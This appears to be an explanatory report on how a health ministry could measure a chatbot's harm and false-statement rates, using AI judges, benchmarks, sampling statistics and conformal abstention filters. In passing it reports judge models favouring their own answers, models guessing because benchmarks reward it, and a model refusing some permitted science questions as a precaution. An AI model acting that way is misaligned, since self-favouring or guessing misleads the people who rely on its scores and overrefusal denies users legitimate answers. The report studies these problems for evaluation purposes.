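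Length affects judges differently. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. All 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* showed almost no length bias on one test. Style can matter even more than length. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites an experiment in which starting an answer with an apology shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

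Judges can also favour their own answers. Ansari and colleagues compared the place each judge gave its own answer with the average place the other seven judges gave it. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average and by 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers didn't remove the bias, which was slightly smaller when the judges could see them. Physicians hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so the experiment can't show which rankings were medically right.

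Judges also favour answers from related models. Awuni and colleagues found that answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same model family than from other judges. Familiarity may explain much of this gap. The judges gave each token of an answer from their own family about twice the probability they gave to tokens from other families, and adjusting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, also found judges modestly more lenient towards their own family.

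Rubrics don't remove AI judges' bias toward their own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that this bias could move a model's HealthBench score by up to 10 points. Even when the criterion was whether code passed a particular test, most judges were more likely to wrongly pass their own failed answers than those of unrelated models. A majority vote among five model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

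Of the 20 models tested as judges in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight favoured their own answers, nine marked them down and three did neither. The ministry should still choose a judge from a different developer than the chatbot's, and check its scores against clinicians' judgements.

### A different judge, a different result

These biases are large enough to change published results. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the models on a panel altered 18.5% of outcomes, compared with a panel balanced across model families. The average family advantage, 6.7 points, was larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of a popular leaderboard.

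Safety scores also depend on the judge, the software that decides whether an answer is harmful. Li and colleagues cite work in which changing the judge moved the measured success rate of attacks on a model by nearly 30 percentage points. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlations between judges' verdicts on the same answers, so it reports results under several judges. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that organisations use different judges, which makes their safety results hard to compare.

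*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four specialised safety judges with human labels on 2,746 answers produced by attempts to get around models' safeguards. Half of the answers were harmful, and many of the judges did little better than chance. The test was hard because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, which left out the obvious refusals. The judges were also older models. On a different set of difficult comparisons, *Reliability without Validity* measured chance-corrected agreement with the correct verdicts at 0.31 for GPT-4o and 0.88 for the much newer Claude Opus 4.6.

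For some kinds of request, the four safety judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong. Judge models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement can't replace human labels.

### When harm is rarer than the judge's mistakes

Even a very good judge struggles to count rare events. Its accuracy consists of sensitivity, the share of truly harmful answers it flags, and specificity, the share of harmless answers it passes.

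Suppose the ministry's chatbot gives 100,000 answers, of which 10 are harmful. The judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 1% of harmless ones, so its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.99.

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 |
| Passed | 1 | 98,990 | 98,991 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

Fewer than one in 100 flagged answers are harmful, so reporting the flagged rate of about 1% as the harm rate would give a figure 100 times too high.

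The total is also almost useless for judging whether the chatbot is safe. This chatbot gives 10 harmful answers in 100,000, which is 100 times Certificate A's limit, and gets 1,009 flags. A chatbot with no harmful answers would get about 1,000. The number of false flags typically varies by about 30 between samples, so the assessor couldn't tell the two chatbots apart.

### Correcting the count

If the assessor knows how often the judge is wrong, arithmetic can remove the error on average. The flagged answers consist of harmful ones that the judge caught and harmless ones that it got wrong:

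flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to judge models and added a confidence interval. In the example, the formula gives (0.01009 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89, or about 10 in 100,000, which is the true rate.

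But the assessor has to estimate specificity from a sample of answers that both people and the judge have marked, and an error of a tenth of a percentage point in that estimate is enough to make the result useless. If the estimate is 0.991 instead of 0.99, the formula gives 122 harmful answers in 100,000. If it is 0.989, the formula gives a negative number.

Estimating specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, at 95% confidence, would take about 38,000 human-labelled harmless answers. Narrowing the margin to 10 in 100,000, which is still as large as the rate the assessor wants to measure, would take about 3.8 million, and people could read the original 100,000 answers far faster than they could label that many.

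Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is worth the trouble. Suppose the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity, q, and can mark unlimited answers for free. With a large number of human labels, using them to correct the judge gives a more precise estimate than simply counting failures among them only if

true rate × (1 − true rate) > q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)².

A judge that is right 99% of the time can help only if the true rate is between about 1% and 99%. One that is right 95% of the time can help only if the rate is above about 6%. Certificate B's limit of 1 in 100 is therefore at the edge of the range where even the 99% judge can help, and Certificate A's limit is far outside it. In Lee and colleagues' own test on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, none of seven judges improved on human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

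A weak judge also widens the margin of error, because the denominator of the correction formula, which Fiedler (2026) calls J in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gets close to zero. Other things being equal, halving J doubles the margin of error. J can also depend on which model's answers the judge is reading. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for another's. Applying one model's correction to the other can reverse which of them appears more accurate, so the assessor has to calibrate the judge again if the ministry's supplier replaces the model.

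### Combining people and judge models

An alternative correction, PPI++, is more forgiving of weak judges. The assessor has people label a random sample of the chatbot's answers, has the judge mark all the answers, and calculates

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in sample).

The weight λ depends on how well the judge tracks the human labels. If the judge tracks them badly, λ is close to zero and the estimate is nearly the plain human count. This method needs labelled answers from the same chatbot, and Lee and colleagues show that it is biased if the failure rate in the labelled sample differs from the rate in the answers being assessed. The older formula allows for that difference but requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in both sets of answers. Both methods assume the human labels are correct.

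This is a practical way to get somewhat more information from a few thousand human labels for Certificate B. A random sample of that size for Certificate A would probably contain no harmful answers.

The judge is more useful there as a filter. In the example, clinicians could read just the 1,009 flagged answers, about 1% of the total, and find nine harmful ones without knowing the judge's specificity. They would still have to estimate how many harmful answers the judge missed. That requires either a very large random sample of the passed answers or a good estimate of sensitivity, which requires many examples of real harm. Assessors can write harmful answers to test the judge, but it may detect those more easily than real ones.

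A judge can also withhold a verdict when its uncertainty is high. Badshah and colleagues score the judge's uncertainty and set a cut-off using answers labelled by humans or checked against a reference. Below the cut-off, the judge's error rate should stay under a chosen limit with, say, 95% confidence. Above it, the judge searches the web and tries again, and if its uncertainty is still too high, it passes the answer to a person. With a 20% error limit, one judge could settle about 45% of answers to a set of trivia questions without searching.

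The guarantee requires the labelled answers to come from the same source as the ones the judge will mark, and it covers only the verdicts the judge gives. It also assumes the cut-off was fixed in advance, so trying many cut-offs and keeping the best one requires a stricter calculation.

A judge with a guaranteed low error rate, though, can still miss rare harm. If 10 of 100,000 answers are harmful, a judge that passes every answer without reading any has an error rate of only 0.01% but misses all 10.

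## Measuring how often answers are false

Certificate B is the easier of the ministry's two requests. It allows a material false statement in 1 answer in 100, and people can read enough answers to find failures that common. Researchers also publish a great deal about factual errors, often called hallucinations, in which a model presents as fact a claim that is untrue or that isn't supported by the source it should rely on. But the published rates are hard to use because one model can give false answers to 10% of the questions on one test and 55% on another.

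### Short questions with one right answer

The simplest way to test factual accuracy is to ask a model for single facts, such as names or dates, and compare its replies with an answer key. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions. GPT-4o and Claude, two leading models at the time, each got fewer than half of them right. Some answers in the key were wrong, so *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) corrected the set and cut it to 1,000 questions. Models take this version without web search or other tools, so it tests what they remember from training.

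Short answers are easy to grade, but health chatbots usually respond with several paragraphs. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* does not establish whether a model that improves on short-answer questions also makes fewer errors in long answers.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder test, built for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as health, law and software engineering. Software wrote the questions from authoritative sources to test facts that only an expert would know, and the designers tried them on existing models to keep the set difficult. One question asks for the heating value of coke made from coal, in million Btu per short ton. The answer key gives 24.8, so "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

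Models get no web access, and their instructions are to answer only when confident. The net score is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions,

so declining costs nothing, whereas tests that give credit only for correct answers encourage guessing. A model that declined every question would score zero. When the test came out in November 2025, that would have put it fourth out of 36 models, because only three scored above zero. Claude Opus 4.1 led with 4.8.

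Models have improved a lot since then. In October 2026 the company launched a new version without the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Gemini 4 Carbon leads that version's leaderboard with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46 (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 2026). Across 86 models, scores on the public and secret questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points, so memorised questions probably aren't inflating the scores.

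### Three error rates from one set of answers

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 on the original version on 1 September 2026. For every 1,000 questions, its published percentages work out as follows:

| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Correct | 672 |
| Partly correct | 24 |
| False | 238 |
| Declined | 66 |

The model gave a false answer to 24% of all questions, or 25% of those it tried to answer. Yet its official "hallucination rate" is 72.6%. That measure leaves out the correct answers and looks only at what the model did with the rest:

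hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + declined).

The 72.6% figure is about three times the share of answers that are false. It is still useful because it shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it can't give the right one. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that this rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, which also answered slightly more questions correctly.

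The model that knows the most isn't necessarily the one that makes the fewest false statements. These shares follow from the scores on the October 2026 version:

| Model | Correct | False | Partly correct or declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 36% |

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, but it gives more than four times as many false answers as Carbon. The ministry might well prefer Carbon, provided that the chatbot directs people to useful help when it declines to answer. Even 5% is five times Certificate B's limit, although the two figures can't be compared directly, because few members of the public ask questions like those behind the leaderboard, such as what the heating value of coke is.

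### Answers that should stick to a document

The ministry's chatbot has a database of patient leaflets, so the assessor also needs to know whether it reports them faithfully. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes four tests from Google, covering answers from memory, from web searches, about images and from supplied documents. In the document test, the model receives a text of up to 32,000 tokens and a task, such as summarising the results of a medical study, with instructions to use only that text.

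Two judge models then check the answer. It fails if even one claim lacks support in the document. It also fails if it avoids the request, because a model could otherwise score well with statements too vague to fault, such as saying that a company "faced challenges" when asked why its revenue fell.

In December 2025 the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave passing answers to 74.2% of requests. By March 2026 GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Evasive answers also count as failures, and the judges make mistakes, so this doesn't mean that a quarter of GPT-5.2's answers contained falsehoods. In a sample of 320 answers, the judges agreed with human raters on only 72% and 76%.

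Faithfulness also differs from truth. A chatbot passes a faithfulness test if it accurately repeats an outdated leaflet, and fails if it adds a correct warning from its training. Certificate B treats the ministry's current guidance as the truth, so for that certificate faithfulness is close to truth if somebody keeps the leaflets up to date.

### Splitting a long answer into claims

A long answer may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. FActScore, a method that Min and colleagues published in 2023, splits an answer into short claims, checks each against a trusted source and calculates the share that the source supports. They tried it on biographies and found that Wikipedia supported 58% of the claims ChatGPT made at the time.

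Suppose someone asks the ministry's chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen with ramipril, and it replies:

> Ramipril is an ACE inhibitor. It relaxes your blood vessels. Ibuprofen can make it less effective and can harm the kidneys when you take the two together. Paracetamol is usually a better choice for pain. Adults can take up to 6 grams of it a day.

The assessor first rewrites this as claims that make sense on their own, which means replacing each "it" with the name of the drug. Then comes the check against the ministry's guidance:

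| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Ramipril is an ACE inhibitor | Supported |
| Ramipril relaxes blood vessels | Supported |
| Ibuprofen can make ramipril less effective | Supported |
| Ibuprofen with ramipril can harm the kidneys | Supported |
| For people on ramipril, paracetamol is usually a better choice for pain than ibuprofen | Supported |
| Adults can take up to 6 grams of paracetamol a day | Contradicted (the limit is 4 grams) |

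The score is 5/6, or 83%. The method shows exactly where the error is, which a single mark for the whole answer would not. But the score gives a dangerous overdose the same weight as a remark about blood vessels. If the chatbot added ten more true facts about ramipril, the score would rise to 15/16, or 94%, even though the answer would still contain the overdose.

Omissions don't lower the score. The first two sentences alone would get 100% without answering the question. Emphasis doesn't affect the score either. The chatbot could open with several true sentences about how many people take ibuprofen without trouble and mention the kidneys only in the last line. Every claim would pass, but some readers would stop before reaching that line.

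One remedy is to write down in advance what a good answer must include. In the FACTS image test, people list the essential facts for each question, and an answer must cover most of them without contradicting any known fact. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a model's description of a painted mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it said the artist's signature was white when it was black. A health ministry wouldn't want to withhold a certificate over that error. Artificial Analysis uses a rule closer to Certificate B in its version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion.

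The assessor also has to convert errors per claim into errors per answer. If each claim has a probability p of being false, and errors are independent, the share of n-claim answers with at least one false claim is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each answer makes 20 claims and one claim in 1,000 is false, about 2% of answers contain a falsehood, which is twice Certificate B's limit. Meeting the limit would require an error rate of about 1 in 2,000 claims, counting only material ones. The requirement is probably somewhat looser in practice because errors tend to cluster, as a model that misunderstands a question may get several things wrong at once.

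### Why the same model gets different error rates

The 10% and 55% at the start of this section are Claude Opus 4.5's results on two of the FACTS tests. It gave false answers to about 55% of the questions when it had to rely on memory and about 10% when it could search the web. Search surely helped, but the two tests also used different questions, so we can't attribute the whole gap to web access.

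Test designers often pick questions that models get wrong. For the FACTS memory test, they kept only questions that five other models had all failed to answer correctly. This stops the test from becoming too easy, but it also guarantees a high error rate, because easy questions don't count toward the score.

The FACTS search test required every answer to be unique and, in the view of three raters, unlikely to change within five years. These requirements make marking reliable, but they exclude some difficult questions and much of what makes health advice hard, such as changes in guidance like those on daily aspirin.

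The same model can also do well on one test and poorly on another. OpenAI's o3 scored 74.8% on the search test but only 36.2% on the document test, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1%. The search score alone would have been a poor guide to how well o3 would keep to a document such as a leaflet.

The way a test scores declined questions can change which model ranks higher. On the memory test, o3 answered 57.0% of questions correctly and GPT-5 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined 13.3% of the questions and o3 only 1.9%, so GPT-5 gave false answers to about 31% and o3 to about 41%. GPT-5 was less accurate but made clearly fewer false statements, which are what Certificate B counts.

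Models also decline for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. Claude Fable 5 refuses some science questions as a safety precaution, and Anthropic offers a fallback that passes them to an older model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports the effect on its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With the fallback, it scored 93.18%. When the testers counted the refusals as failures, it scored 55.56% and dropped from second place to 94th. Both scores are correct, but the higher one measures the two models together.

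### Tests of finished products

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing the product that people use. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC published a large study of this kind. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages, then graded about 3,000 answers. They judged each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, and whether it separated opinion from fact.

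The study's best-known result is that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. The most common problem was sourcing, such as a missing or misleading reference, which affected 31% of answers, so the 45% is not an error rate, though people often quote it as one. Major problems with accuracy affected 20% of answers, which is the figure to compare with Certificate B and is 20 times its limit. The answers date from the middle of 2025 and concern fast-moving events, so they are poor evidence of how often a late-2026 model gets a question about ibuprofen wrong.

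Stanford researchers found similar problems in legal research tools in 2024. They put more than 200 questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which look up case law before they answer. Depending on the product, 17% to 33% of the answers were false or cited a source that didn't support them. Some questions were meant to be difficult, so the error rate might be lower in ordinary legal work.

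Product studies are closer to what the ministry wants than general benchmarks are, but they cover other products. In *Powering LLM Regulation through Data*, Pasfield (2025) argues that the further a use is from a benchmark's data, the less certain it is that a higher score means a better service. He proposes certifying each use separately, with questions that experts in the field write and keep partly secret. The assessor would build essentially the same test for the ministry.

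### Certificate B after 1,000 answers

Suppose the ministry runs a limited trial. The assessor draws 1,000 answers at random, applies the definition of a material false statement and finds 12. The estimated rate is 1.2%. Another 1,000 answers from the same trial might have contained 9 or 15, so the assessor also works out which true rates are compatible with the result. A standard formula for this, the Wilson interval, is

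(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of answers and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.012 and n = 1,000, the interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.1%.

Certificate B's limit of 1% lies inside that interval. The chatbot may be comfortably within the limit, or it may give twice as many false answers as the ministry allows. The measured rate of 1.2% is above the limit, but the difference is within the margin of error, so the data don't support either passing or failing the chatbot.

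The assessor can work out beforehand which counts of false answers would justify passing or failing the chatbot. If the true rate were exactly 1%, a sample of 1,000 answers would contain four or fewer false ones about 3% of the time, and five or fewer about 7% of the time. To keep the risk of a wrong pass below 5%, the assessor can pass the chatbot only if the count is four or lower. By the same reasoning, a count of 16 or more would show that the chatbot is over the limit. A count from 5 to 15 is not strong enough evidence for either decision.

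A chatbot with a true rate of 0.8% is within the limit but would get the certificate only about one time in ten. A larger sample would narrow the interval. If 120 of 10,000 answers were false, the interval would be about 1.0% to 1.4%, just enough to show that the true rate exceeds the limit. The three clinicians would need a combined 1,000 hours to read that many answers.

The interval accounts only for chance in drawing the sample. If the clinicians overlook a third of the false statements, the sample really contains 18, and the interval is too low. It is also too low if the volunteers in a trial ask easier questions than the public will.

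### What the average hides

Now suppose the count is four, so the chatbot qualifies, but all four false answers concern medicines in pregnancy, the topic of only 40 of the 1,000 questions. The overall rate is 0.4%, but the rate on this topic is 10%, with an interval of about 4% to 23%. Certificate B would be correct but of very little use to a pregnant woman, who would have a 65% chance of getting at least one false answer if she asked ten such questions and the errors were independent.

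A model's performance can realistically differ a lot between topics. When AA-Omniscience came out, Jackson and colleagues found that the top models in its six fields came from three different companies, so the best model overall didn't lead in every field.

The average can hide a high error rate in one language in the same way. If the ministry added a Polish service that received 3% of the traffic, a 20% error rate in Polish would raise the overall rate by about 0.6 percentage points. A chatbot that made few errors in English could still have an overall rate below 1%.

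A separate limit for each group would address this, but each group would then need its own sample. Even if all 40 answers about pregnancy had been correct, the true rate of false answers on that topic could still have been as high as 7%. With 1,000 answers for each of twenty groups, the assessor would have to read 20,000 answers. The assessor would also have to choose the groups in advance, because anyone who searches through enough groups afterwards will find one that looks bad by chance.

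A chatbot's records may show the topic and language of a question, but they also rarely show the user's age or whether the user has trouble reading. The assessor can't sample these groups separately unless the ministry asks users who they are, and many people use a chatbot for health questions because they don't have to say.

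## Guaranteeing accuracy by letting the model abstain

A chatbot that replied "I don't know" to every question would meet Certificate B, because it would never make a false statement, but it would be useless. One that declined only the questions it was likely to get wrong could be both useful and accurate, and its designers might even be able to choose its error rate in advance. Researchers call declining to answer in this way "abstention".

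### Why models make false statements

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces false statements to the two stages of a model's training. Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base model, which can continue any text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant.

Their analysis of pretraining starts with a simpler task. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random errors, and sort it into valid and invalid. Any language model can do the sorting if we call a statement valid whenever the model's probability of writing it is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. If the sorter accepts a false statement, the model has a real chance of writing that statement. If it rejects a true one, the model has given that statement too little probability, and most of the missing probability must have gone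 to errors. A model that sorts badly therefore also writes falsehoods. For any base model, even one trained only on true text,

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements. V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, concerns calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Here δ is the gap between how often statements above the 1/E line occur in the training text and how often they occur in the model's own output. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions simply by scaling some probabilities up or down.

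Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. For facts like these, the error rate depends on how many appear only once in the training data. If 20% of the birthday statements concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else, a base model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts small corrections and comes to about 18% with 100 million training statements and δ = 0. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen exactly once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. A rare side effect mentioned in only one case report is similar to a birthday that appears only once.

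The bound covers calibrated base models, but the models the public uses have been post-trained. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would make no errors if it answered a fixed set of questions from a database, used a calculator for arithmetic and replied "I don't know" to everything else. It escapes the bound because its output looks nothing like the training text, which makes δ large. Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the paper, said in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that post-training could in principle eliminate false statements.

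*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) notes that a standard language model gives every text some probability, including false ones. Its chance of producing a false text is therefore never exactly zero, but Certificate B doesn't require it to be.

### Scoring that discourages guessing

Even if post-training can teach models to abstain, they still guess a lot. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the tests that developers try to do well on. Suppose two models each know the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 300, while the second guesses and gets 60 of them right. On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, the first model scores 700 and the second scores 760, despite making 240 false statements.

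Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t). A model with probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points:

| Chance of being right | Expected score from answering |
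|---|---|
| 99% | 0.9 |
| 95% | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0 |
| 80% | −1.0 |

Under this rule the guesser in the example would score −1,400 and the model that abstained would still have 700.

In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues reported that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, used a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" could still score lower than an answer containing false details. AA-Omniscience, released two months later, does penalise errors. Its net score applies the same rule with t = 0.5, so a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure, a much lower threshold than a health ministry would want.

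It is harder to tell what developers reward in training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the paper, acknowledges that evaluations set the wrong incentives and that GPT-5 still hallucinates, though much less than earlier models. The hallucination rate of OpenAI's models on AA-Omniscience later fell, which shows that a developer can get a model to guess less, but not how OpenAI did it.

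Even universal adoption would only reward models for being careful, without guaranteeing accuracy. With t = 0.99, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. That would satisfy Certificate B if the model's confidence were accurate, but a model can be "99% sure" and right only 90% of the time. Testers can check for this by setting several confidence targets and seeing whether the error rate stays within the limit each one implies. The rule also penalizes errors equally regardless of the harm they could cause, so a wrong dose counts the same as a wrong date.

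### Choosing a threshold from labelled answers

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that copes with inaccurate confidence by using labelled examples to set the threshold. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied it to the claims in a model's answer. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Collect questions like those the system will receive, have the model answer them, and split each answer into claims. People label each claim true or false.
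2. Give every claim a confidence score. The most promising method in their tests was to have the model answer the same question five more times and count how often the new answers supported the claim.
3. For each answer, write down the score of its highest-scoring false claim. A threshold at that level removes every falsehood in the answer. If the answer has no false claims, write down the lowest possible score.
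4. Sort these n numbers from lowest to highest. Choose an acceptable error rate, α, and take the number in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. That is the threshold.
5. In use, delete every claim that scores at or below the threshold, and have the model join the remaining claims into an answer.

With 99 labelled answers and α = 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest number. A new question's number is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among these 99. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the threshold, in which case the filter removes every false claim. This works however poor the confidence scores are, but poor scores raise the threshold, so the filter deletes more claims.

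Here is the earlier answer about ibuprofen and ramipril, with invented scores and a threshold of 0.80:

| Claim | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ramipril is an ACE inhibitor | 0.98 | Kept |
| Ramipril relaxes blood vessels | 0.95 | Kept |
| Paracetamol is usually a better choice for pain | 0.88 | Kept |
| Ibuprofen can make ramipril less effective | 0.84 | Kept |
| Ibuprofen with ramipril can harm the kidneys | 0.76 | Deleted, though true |
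| Adults can take up to 6 grams of paracetamol a day | 0.55 | Deleted, and false |

The filter removed the overdose, but it also removed the warning about the kidneys. Real filters make this mistake too. *IntroConformal* (2026) reports that its filter for image descriptions removed a true claim about a wine glass on a table because the claim scored 0.927, below the threshold of 0.940.

### What the guarantee covers

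The theorem guarantees that at least a fraction 1 − α of the filtered answers will contain no false claim, on average over new questions and over all the sets of labelled examples that the assessor might have drawn. The guarantee holds if the new questions are exchangeable with the labelled ones, as if the labelled ones had been picked at random from the combined set.

With α at 1%, this guarantee closely resembles Certificate B, but it doesn't apply to the particular answer a user sees. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) explain in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* that an exact guarantee for every individual question is impossible without strong assumptions about the data.

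The filter can also meet its target on average while doing badly on one topic. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, ran the original method on health questions with a target of 80%. It met the target overall, but only 73% of answers were free of false claims in the group most prone to them, compared with 84% in the least prone group. Setting a separate threshold for each group fixes this but requires a labelled sample for each.

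When few answers are labelled, the results depend partly on luck. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 answers into halves, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it. The share of answers without false claims varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, partly because the test halves were small. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes experiments with 30 labelled answers and targets of up to 95%. At 95%, the formula picks the 30th of the 30 numbers, so one unusually bad answer sets the threshold for every answer.

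The guarantee also does not extend to later questions that differ from the labelled ones. When Noh and colleagues set thresholds on easier health questions and tested them on harder ones, their method fell to between 65% and 77%, depending on the group, against a target of 80%. Estimating how the questions had changed and adjusting the labelled sample raised this to between 75% and 84%, but the adjustment requires some of the new questions.

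A new model causes the same problem. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set thresholds using claims written by GPT-4, then applied those thresholds to answers from other models. Accuracy could fall below the target, especially on maths problems. It also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the labelled examples restored accuracy but left many more answers empty.

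In the theorem, "false" means only that the labeller marked a claim as false. In Cherian and colleagues' medical experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled claims by comparing them with reference answers, many of which a language model had written. When a model does the labelling, any mistakes it makes therefore carry over into the guarantee.

Some conformal guarantees cover a set of candidate answers rather than a single answer. The method in *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) produces several candidates and limits the risk that none of them is acceptable. If it can't meet the chosen limit, it abstains. The set could help a pharmacist who can pick out the right candidate, but a member of the public might pick the wrong one.

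### How much of the answer survives

Noh and colleagues compared three methods on the same answers to health questions. The table shows the share of claims each method kept when aiming for a given share of answers with no false claims:

| Method | 80% target | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Cherian and colleagues | 56% | 31% | 18% |
| Noh and colleagues | 71% | 50% | 30% |

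That is a lot of progress in two years, but even the newest method deletes 70% of the claims when the target is 95%, and Certificate B requires 99%.

These figures depend heavily on the answers and the scoring. In Mohri and Hashimoto's test on biographies written by GPT-4, the filter raised the share of error-free answers from about a quarter to 80% while keeping around half the claims. The health answers came mainly from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and the filter would probably delete fewer claims from current models' answers. If 95% of a model's answers already contain no false claims, a 95% target requires almost no deletions.

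Cherian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo a typical health question, how often people need a shingles vaccine. At a 90% target, the filter removed nearly all of the answer, which had given the recommended age, the number of doses and the gap between them. Their alternative keeps most of each answer but attaches a lower probability that it is correct, 63% in this case. Those probabilities were accurate on average, but the ministry could hardly publish health advice with a 63% chance of being free of errors.

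An answer with every claim deleted counts as correct, because it contains nothing false. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting how many answers are non-empty and how accurate those are. They also stress that a filter can only delete claims. It can't add a missing warning, and it may create a new omission, as in the ramipril example. Since omissions can do serious harm, a filter that helped the chatbot meet Certificate B could leave it further from meeting Certificate A.

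Deleting claims one by one also breaks answers whose parts depend on each other. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) explains that treating claims separately suits biographies but fails for reasoning, where each step needs the earlier ones. For example, "In that case, take half the dose" is dangerous if the filter has deleted the sentence describing the case. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) proposes steering the model towards answers whose claims all score well, and abstaining if necessary, instead of deleting claims from finished answers. It reports that this produces more useful answers than filtering, particularly when claims depend heavily on one another.

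### Abstention in a narrow task

Defenders of these methods can reply that a guarantee doesn't have to cover every topic a chatbot might discuss. A guarantee that holds only under certain conditions could still be very useful for a narrow task where the questions stay much the same.

*Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (Ravuri and Amarasinghe, 2025) applies abstention to programming. Two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, were used to write 100 programs for each problem. The system ran all the programs on the same test inputs and grouped those that gave identical outputs. If the largest group was big enough, the system returned a program from it, and otherwise it abstained. On a set of demanding problems, this cut the error rate among returned programs from about 65% to 2%. With a stricter threshold, the system made no errors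 and still answered 15.6% of the problems.

The remaining errors at the looser threshold came from misread instructions, which can make many programs produce the same wrong result. A health chatbot could similarly repeat the old advice on daily aspirin in all 100 attempts. Researchers can also run two programs to see exactly whether they agree on the test inputs, but they have no equivalent check for two chatbot answers.

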